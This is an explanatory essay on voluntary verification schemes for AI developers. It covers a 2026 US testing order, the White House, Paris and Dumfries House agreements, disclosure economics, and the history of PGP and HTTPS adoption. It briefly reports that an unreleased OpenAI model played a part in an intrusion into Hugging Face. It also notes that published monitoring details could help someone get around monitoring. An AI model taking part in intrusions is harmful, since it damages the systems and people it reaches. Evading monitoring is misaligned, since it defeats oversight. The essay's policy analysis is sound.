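# Opt-in verification of AI developers and the developers who stay out

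## What opt-in verification is and who stays outside it

Opt-in verification means checking claims about AI systems under schemes that developers can choose whether to join. For example, on 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers who take part can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers who stay out have no obligations under the order, because under section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

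An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, and Trump said at the time that he worried about American companies losing their lead. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the 30 days in the final order are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as some news reports said, so the government sees the model at an earlier stage. The government gets no veto. Developers keep control over when they release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of coverage gaps if major developers decline to take part,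 if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### From a developer's claim to a user's decision

An *attestation* is a statement by a developer about its own system or conduct, in a form that someone else can check. For example, a developer might tell the government that its new model cannot break into a hospital's network without an expert's help, and hand the model over for testing. The *verifier* is the body or program that checks the statement. Under the executive order, federal agencies run classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

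A test result matters only if somebody acts on it, and whoever does is a *relying party*. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive covered models. A hospital that adopts one because of its test result is a relying party. Many hospitals would rent the model through a cloud provider, and a provider that hosted only models with good results would make that decision for all its customers. A relying party that many others must go through is a *gatekeeper*. Browser makers, app stores and chip suppliers can also be gatekeepers.

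The last part of this chain is unclear in the American framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a hospital may have no way to find out which tests its supplier's model went through, or whether the supplier submitted it at all.

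An *opt-in verification regime* checks attestations only from developers or states that choose to take part, called *participants*. All others are *outsiders*, whatever the reason, and the term does not imply blame.

Developers are freer to opt out in some cases than in others. Forlini recounts that, in the same month as the order, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they came back. A developer who saw this might hesitate to decline an invitation to voluntary testing. WilmerHale also expects that parts of the framework may move into procurement standards and contracts, in which case anyone who wants to sell to the federal government would have to meet them.

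### Four schemes that need the developer's consent

Proposals for checking AI developers often include four arrangements besides early access for testing, and each begins with something the developer does.

A developer can sign its models' outputs by attaching a cryptographic signature to an image or text. The signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A successful check shows that the content came from the key holder and that nobody has altered it since.

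A *model registry* is a list of AI models, kept by a government or another body, that gives each model's developer and stated properties. An official or a buyer can use it to find out who is responsible for a model.

Under compute reporting, developers declare how much computing power, or *compute*, they use to train or run AI models. Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs use large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a verifier can check a developer's report against records of chips and electricity.

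A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or an outside reviewer checks it for missing steps and weak evidence.

### Known systems and unknown ones

All four schemes provide information about AI systems that the verifier already knows of, but the public usually wants to know about every system. Let *D* be the set of AI systems that developers have declared and *A* the set of all AI systems that exist. With enough access, a verifier can establish that every system in *D* has some property, such as giving no real help to someone building a biological weapon. To conclude the same about *A*, the verifier also needs to know that developers have declared every system, which no test of a system in *D* can show. Even a flawless safety case for one model doesn't rule out a second model, in the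 same building or another country, that nobody has mentioned. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, and they ask separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

An opt-in scheme can give strong evidence about declared systems but only a little about undeclared ones. For example, when participants account for their own data centres, anyone searching for undeclared data centres has fewer places to look.

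Opt-in verification can also miss models at companies that cooperate. The 30 days in the executive order are counted back from a planned release to partners, so the period never begins for a model that a company builds purely for its own use. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes such internal use as a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. It also reports that a secret, unreleased OpenAI model had a part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed this in July 2026, although it had been working closely with the government on the release of a different model, GPT-5.6, in the run-up to 9 July.

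### Three agreements from late 2026

Between September and December 2026, AI companies endorsed three public texts about safety. Each contains promises that someone could in principle check, but none is a full verification regime.

On 29 September six American companies signed an accord at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to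 outside evaluation and to an independent board committee to review reports on the company's controls.

People inside the company who answer to its board would therefore do much of the checking. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The deadlines came later. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies had until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to establish the internal controls and review committees. The consequences of missing a deadline were unknown. Deadlines still help observers, because whether a company has named an outside evaluator by the new year is a yes-or-no question, unlike whether the company is responsible.

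The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The list stayed open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) showed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, no longer including Sakana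 AI.

Developers who signed the Paris Call committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than the American order. The wording on outside testing is softer. Developers support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but leave open who decides what is appropriate. All signers also promise strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. That promise requires little so far in countries where no authority has set any.

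The declaration creates no body to check any of this. Both the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that need "tangible and immediate results", but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits the word. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacked effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that the signers agreed on no shared risk limits, so each company can still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

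The Dumfries House Principles were launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks. Under the ten broad principles, AI must serve human beings and the environment, it should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) also mentions a more practical provision, a right of appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Thesis9 confirms that no body checks whether companies follow the principles. The foundation never meant to create one, and its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles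 on AI* (2026) says the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

It is hard to say who has joined. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The foundation says only that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among the contributors. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as "developed with" such companies, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, states that they carry no list of signatories. The foundation's account seems the safest to rely on, since it published the text. Without a list of signatories, we can't separate participants from outsiders, and a company that dislikes the principles has nothing to refuse to sign.

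The table covers selected companies and sets these three texts beside an older one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The source for those commitments is the list in Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI*. For the Dumfries House Principles, the table shows only whether the Ditchley Foundation named the company as a contributor.

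| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed | signed | signed | named |
| OpenAI | signed | signed | signed | named |
| Google | signed | signed | no | named |
| Microsoft | signed | no | signed | named |
| Meta | signed | signed | no | not named |
| xAI | signed | signed | no | not named |
| Nvidia | no | signed | no | named |
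| Amazon | signed | no | no | named |
| Mistral AI | signed | no | signed | not named |
| Zhipu.ai | signed | no | no | not named |

Of these ten companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. Even appearing in every column is weak evidence about conduct, judging by an earlier set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House under President Biden. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published about them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 54%. On protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

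These scores measure published evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but does not disclose how can score poorly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such information. Some of the zeros belong to companies that mostly do not develop models and have few weights to protect. But the lack of disclosure also results from how the White House set up the scheme, with no mechanism for monitoring what companies did or for telling the public. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers of future commitments publish a report six months later, listing what they did for each commitment.

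### Five kinds of outsider

Developers stay out of a scheme for different reasons, and the reason affects what a verifier can do next.

*Open refusers* say publicly that they will not join. Meta, for example, said in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The verifier then knows who refused and usually has a stated reason. A name missing from a list is much weaker evidence of refusal. Japan and the United Kingdom were both absent from the Paris Call's first list but appeared on the next day's.

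*Partial signers* join one scheme and skip another, or accept some duties and neglect the rest. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call but not the White House accord. Apple's 13% may be partial participation within a single scheme. Wang and colleagues point out that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. A relying party who sees a familiar name on one list may easily assume that it is on the others.

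Some developers *are not allowed to join, or cannot afford to*. The American testing framework seems to have excluded some of them. Nolan reports, citing sources familiar with the process, that it covers closed models but not *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run or alter them. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would move to closed models with the government's approval. Cost can also keep developers out. The White House accord calls for outside evaluators and an independent board committee, which a company of Google's size can pay for much more easily than a start-up with twenty employees.

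Other developers are *beyond the scheme's legal reach*. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies whose open-weight releases come close to the American frontier and worry Washington most. No American statute or court can easily compel them to hand over a model before release. Washington can still invite them to take part voluntarily, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, accepted an invitation to a voluntary scheme in Seoul. But Washington lacks the pressure it can put on American developers, such as federal contracts and the prospect of a law. The framework's exclusion of open-weight models would also keep the three companies out, though a government can download and test a published open-weight model without the developer's request.

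Finally, there are *those who hide*. The clearest cases come from nuclear history. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began secretly building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, and American intelligence identified it only in 1960. Until then, no inspector could have asked to see the reactor because none knew it existed. A hidden AI developer would put a verifier in the same position. It would send no refusal, and nobody would notice its absence from a list of participants, so the verifier would have to find it before trying to persuade or test it.

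## What can be inferred when a developer declines

Suppose a government offers to test a developer's new model and the developer says no. Customers have no test result, but they know the developer turned down the chance to get one. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, and they first concluded that customers should assume the worst. That conclusion rests on assumptions that often fail for AI developers, so depending on the testing scheme, a refusal can be anything from strong evidence of a problem to no evidence at all.

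### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller can label the box or leave it blank, but cannot lie. If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a blank box is empty. Buyers pay only for the smallest number of apples consistent with the label, so the seller does best by writing the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back data about a product but cannot misreport them. He called the buyer's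 attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose that AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody proves anything, customers expect 50 from everyone, so every developer above 50 gains by proving its score. The remaining developers have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Those above 25 then gain by proving their scores, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

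The argument holds only if proof is free and lies are impossible or easy to catch. Grossman's example is a diamond that the buyer can return if it weighs less than the seller guaranteed. Customers must also know that the developer has evidence. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which would be hard for anyone outside an AI company to do.

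Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. For example, if a developer ran forty safety tests and published ten good results, a careful reader would assume that the other thirty were no better than the weakest of the ten. Developers who opt in to verification can therefore withhold information too.

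### When disclosure has a cost

Proving a safety score takes staff time and outside evaluators, and may give away secrets. Suppose that all this costs a developer as much as 10 points of its score are worth. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the result, which goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Let *T* be the score at which a developer doesn't care whether it discloses, and *c* the cost. Disclosing leaves it with *T* − *c*. Staying silent gets it the average score of the silent developers, who are all those below *T*. At the threshold the two are equal:

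*T* − *c* = average of all scores below *T*

When scores are spread evenly from 0, the average below *T* is *T*/2. With a disclosure cost of 10, the equation becomes *T* − 10 = *T*/2, so *T* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and customers correctly expect their average score to be 10. A developer scoring 15 would keep only 5 after paying for disclosure, so it stays silent and gets 10. A developer scoring 30 would keep 20, so it discloses.

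In this example, the threshold for disclosing is always twice the cost, and the average score of developers who stay silent equals the cost. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses, and customers again expect 50 from everyone. The same scheme can cost some developers far more than others, relative to their size. If joining costs Google 2 points and a start-up 40, customers should expect a score of about 2 from Google if it refuses and about 40 from the start-up if it does.

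### Developers with no evidence to show

Some developers are silent because they have never run the tests. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not harm the firm's business. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

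For example, 900 developers might have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with disclosure again free. One hundred of them have no evidence, and their average score is 50. The other 800 have evidence they can show or hide. Smith's version of the equation gives a threshold of 25, so the 200 developers with evidence of a score below 25 hide it. Their average is 12.5. The silent group then has 300 members, and its average is (100 × 50 + 200 × 12.5) / 300 = 25. A developer that hides a score of 5 is therefore treated as a 25, and so are the 100 developers with no evidence, even though they average 50.

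When more developers lack evidence, it is easier for those with unfavorable results to stay silent and pass as one of them. Dye's model treats having evidence as a matter of chance, but an AI developer can choose not to look for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, since they might then have to disclose what they found. Customers who punish silence harshly could therefore lead developers to gather less evidence. Requiring every developer to run certain tests would help even if publication stayed voluntary, because no developer could then claim to have no results.

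### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on buyers working out what silence means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, a silent sender must have a 1, since a sender with a 2 would do better by reporting it.

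Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so silence was bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' expectations of what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and how much they withheld closely followed those expectations.

Trusting customers can keep some developers silent even when disclosure is free. In an invented case, half of customers ignore a developer's silence and expect 50, while the other half work out the true average of the silent developers. The threshold *T*, below which developers stay silent, then solves *T* = (50 + *T*/2) / 2, which gives about 33. A third of developers stay silent, even though all of them have proof and could show it for free.

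Players in a laboratory can get feedback within minutes, but a hospital that buys an untested model may run it for years before a serious gap shows up, if it ever does. Relying parties for AI are therefore probably closer to the receivers who got no repeated feedback. Gatekeepers such as cloud providers see many more models and incidents than a single hospital does, so they have a better chance of learning.

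### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

The models above assume an accurate check. When a check is lax, the developers who join may be worse than those who stay out. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of such seals, were less trustworthy than websites without one.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites, about half a million in all. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman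 compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail these tests.

A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. From Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A site that sends its users large amounts of junk mail has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and it will apply if it expects to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change from any member.

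Edelman thinks that the seal kept its value for so long because users were slow to learn. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe and gave the seal a good name, and less reputable ones could then buy it. When he went through old member lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, but 3.4% among the 1,554 members of January 2006. (He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are estimates.)

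TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not restrict spyware or the amount of email, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But users wrongly took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe also failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out yearly recertifications it had promised, according to the FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency.

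BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better. It examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, about 1%, though three sites are too few to support a firm conclusion. The process was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Users could infer nothing from a missing seal because almost no sites had one. About 2.5% of the sites without it were untrustworthy, the same as for all sites.

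In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) recommend that AI certificates rely on independent assessors who gather their own evidence and keep checking after the first award, so that developers cannot adopt a standard in name only. They also warn that if an assessment is too burdensome, developers who meet the standard may decline to apply. Their refusals would then look the same as those of developers who expect to fail.

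### Putting numbers on a refusal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these effects. All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers have serious safety gaps. Of these, 60% refuse a check, which makes 18 refusals. Of the 70 developers without serious gaps, 20% refuse, which makes 14. There are 32 refusals in total, and 18 of them come from developers with gaps:

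18 / (18 + 14) = 56%

A refusal raises the probability of a serious gap from 30% to 56%. That would justify a closer look at the developer but not treating it as unsafe, since 14 of the 32 refusers have no serious gap. Joining lowers the probability to 18%, even before anyone sees a test result, because 12 of the 68 developers who join have serious gaps.

The result depends on how much more often developers with gaps refuse than developers without them. In the table, the starting probability stays at 30% and only the two refusal rates change.

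| Invented scheme | Refusal rate with gaps | Refusal rate without gaps | Chance of a gap after refusing | Chance of a gap after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Cheap and confidential | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Expensive or widely distrusted | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Hardly anyone joins | 99% | 98% | 30% | 18% |
| Lax, and useful to weak developers | 30% | 60% | 18% | 43% |

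In the last row, as with the TRUSTe seal, a developer that stays out is more likely to be trustworthy than one that joins. The row above it is closer to BBBOnLine. Joining is evidence that a developer is trustworthy, but refusing leaves the probability at 30% because nearly every developer refuses.

### Innocent reasons for refusing

Developers can have good reasons to decline verification. These reasons weaken the inference that a developer who declines has gaps, but only if they apply to developers without gaps about as much as to developers with them.

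Trade secrets often explain why a developer declines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons for companies to say little about their training data. These reasons apply to careful developers as much as to careless ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that publishing the details of a monitoring system could help someone get around it, whereas describing the methods used to align a model will generally not reveal specific weaknesses. Security is therefore a weaker reason for withholding general alignment methods than for withholding monitoring details.

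Even a developer that wants to warn people may keep quiet because of its competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. If it publishes a warning, people can defend themselves, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning is worth 10 to the laboratory and that the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. When it does, an ordinary laboratory loses 4 and an advanced one loses 12, because the advanced one has a bigger lead to lose. Their expected losses from warning are therefore 2 and 6. The ordinary laboratory warns whenever the effort of preparing the warning is below 10 − 2 = 8, but the advanced one only when it is below 10 − 6 = 4. The advanced laboratory therefore stays silent more often, even though it is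 no more careless, and the public still misses a warning it could have used. Ding's result is theoretical, and he notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its model Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule.

*Legal risk* may lead any developer to decline if its duties are unclear, and Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused the EU's code of practice. But it raises the refusal rate more among developers that know of a serious gap, because they have more to fear from a written record that a court or regulator might later demand. A refusal on legal grounds is therefore still somewhat informative. Staying silent also carries legal risk. Smith mentions fear of lawsuits over late disclosure as one reason managers often publish bad news voluntarily, which the simple models fail to predict.

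*Cost* matters most for small developers, as the thresholds above show, and *distrust of the verifier* depends on who the verifier is. A Chinese developer might refuse to give an unreleased model to testers who work with the US National Security Agency, however safe the model is, and an American developer might likewise refuse a Chinese agency. If nearly every developer in a country would refuse, one developer's refusal is little evidence that its model is unsafe.

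### When a refusal is informative

A refusal is informative when developers with safety gaps are clearly more likely to refuse than comparable developers without them. This is plausible if the check is strict, joining is easy, most similar developers have joined, and the developer is known to have the evidence. The developer must also have received a real invitation. The American testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so the absence of Moonshot AI's models from it is no evidence about their safety. A developer of closed models can choose whether to join, but if nobody publishes who took part, only the government can draw a conclusion from a refusal.

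The Paris Call has a public list of signers, but its promises are soft enough that a developer with serious gaps could sign without much worry. Google's and Meta's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that they have such gaps, and Mistral AI's signature is weak evidence that it does not.

A verifier can learn more by removing innocent reasons for refusing and then asking again. It can pay for the test, keep the results confidential, or let the developer choose among several qualified testers. In the first example, 32 developers refused, 18 of them with serious gaps. If 3 of those 18 and 10 of the other 14 accept the better offer, 19 developers still refuse, 15 of them with serious gaps. The probability that a developer who refuses has a serious gap therefore rises from 56% to 79%.

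## Why PGP stalled and TLS became the default

In 2015, most web pages loaded without encryption, so a site without it gave readers no particular reason to worry. Five years later, nearly all pages loaded over encrypted connections, and in 2026 Google's Chrome browser began to stop users before they opened a public site without one. Email users have had similar tools since 1991, but very few use them. Both schemes began as voluntary, so comparing them can help explain what leads those who stay out to join.

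### Two ways to find out whose key it is

To sign messages, a person first uses a program to generate two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. For each message, the program computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key to make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check shows that the holder of the matching private key signed the message, but not who the holder is. An impostor can generate a pair of keys, put Alice's name on the public one, and sign messages that pass the check.

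PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Phil Zimmermann released as free software in 1991, relies on its users to solve this problem. In its *web of trust* (Clark, van Oorschot et al., *SoK*, 2021), users vouch for each other's keys and need no approval from a company or a government. Suppose Alice has checked Bob's key in person and trusts his judgement. If Bob has signed Carol's key, Alice can accept it without having met Carol.

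TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. HTTPS is ordinary web traffic (HTTP) sent through TLS. In TLS, organisations called *certificate authorities* vouch for the keys. An authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, such as example.com, and signs a certificate that ties the name to the site's public key. Every browser has a list of authorities that its maker trusts. When a user opens a page, the browser checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on the list, and shows a full-page warning if it doesn't.

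Visitors to a bank's website therefore never have to decide whether to trust a key, because the browser maker has decided for them. But they depend on every authority on the list. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues point out in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that any of these authorities can usually issue a certificate for any website. As a result, one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

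### PGP's record

The best evidence on email comes from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), which analysed 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users at a large university over 27 years. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used PGP or its main rival, S/MIME. Of the emails, 2.8% were digitally signed and 0.06% were encrypted.

Users were six times as likely to choose S/MIME as PGP. S/MIME uses certificates, often issued by the user's own organisation, instead of a web of trust, but it stalled too. So the web of trust can't be the only reason so few people protect their email. Getting started wasn't the only obstacle either, because S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates still encrypted, on average, only 3.36% of their emails to each other.

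PGP users have to collect other people's keys and decide about each one separately, which becomes impractical beyond a small group. If someone steals a private key, its owner must, in Zimmermann's words, "spread the word and hope everyone hears about it". He also wrote that PGP was for people "who prefer to pack their own parachutes". But Clark and colleagues think these difficulties explain only part of PGP's failure. They cite a survey of more than 400 people in which half of those who didn't encrypt their email said they didn't know how. The rest thought it unnecessary, didn't care, or expected the effort to be wasted.

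Some PGP developers think email encryption could still succeed. Sequoia PGP's *Yes, We Want Cryptographic Protection for Email* (2021) concedes that PGP has flaws but points out that the messaging app Signal received $50 million. The developers want popular mail programs to encrypt messages automatically whenever the recipient's program can decrypt them. Ordinary users would then get encryption without choosing it, much as they do with HTTPS.

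PGP fared no better among programmers, who should find it easier. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software, let developers upload PGP signatures with their files. Stufft reports in *Removing PGP from PyPI* that it received about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 keys in the three years before an audit in May 2023. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers, where users would look for them. Nearly half of the rest had other problems, such as having expired, which left only 36% of the keys usable for checking signatures. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. PyPI now ignores uploaded PGP signatures.

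### Rules and goodwill in four software registries

Signing was optional for PyPI's developers. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared PyPI with three other registries, one of which requires signatures. The table gives the results for 2023. The last column is the share of items with a signature multiplied by the share of signatures that were valid.

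| Registry | Contents | Policy on signing | Items signed | Signatures valid | Items with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java software | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Software containers | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| PyPI | Python software | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | None stated | 0.1% | 23.9% | under 0.1% |

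The gap between Maven Central and the others suggests that a registry's rules affect signing far more than developers' willingness to sign. But developers weren't assigned to registries at random, so Java developers might care more about signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues assume that developers behave similarly across registries. Changes within a single registry are better evidence because they involve mostly the same people. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and signing fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about where its software came from, and signing there rose a few months later.

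News of attacks had no such effect. In April 2019 a break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing hardly changed. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which hackers reached many organisations through a software supplier, made no discernible difference at any of the four registries, and neither did the government guidance that followed. These developers had good reasons to sign and plenty of official advice to do so, but almost none did unless the registry required it.

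Maven Central's signing rule produced signatures, but more than a quarter of them failed verification, mostly because the public key had expired or was missing. Some developers had signed with keys that had already expired. Docker Hub's signing tool checks each signature when creating it, so all of them were valid, but hardly anyone used the tool. No registry in the study combined a rule, which increased the number of signatures, with a tool that improved their quality.

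Developers who had signed a package once usually went on signing it. Outside Maven Central, a new version was about 40 times as likely to be signed if an earlier version was. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part is getting developers to start. Some of the difference may arise because developers who choose to sign once are probably keener on signing than the rest.

### How HTTPS spread

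HTTPS has existed since the mid-1990s, but in 2015 it still accounted for only about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). One reason was the price of certificates. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) reports that the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 that year for a one-year certificate covering one domain. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and they had to repeat the work every year or so. About one certificate in five expired before its owner renewed it.

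Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting one. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sets it a task that only someone in control of the domain can do, such as placing a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate after checking that the task was done. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program renews it automatically. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, on a budget of about $3 million a year.

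These certificates worked in existing browsers from the start because IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, vouched for them. An earlier free scheme, DANE, would have let sites publish their keys through the internet's domain name system, but browsers had to change first. No major browser supported it while so few sites used it, and sites gained nothing from it without browser support.

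Many site owners got TLS without doing anything, because hosting companies such as Squarespace obtained certificates for large numbers of customers at once. This would have been much harder if each certificate had cost money. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without TLS fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, and by the end about 30,000 used Let's Encrypt.

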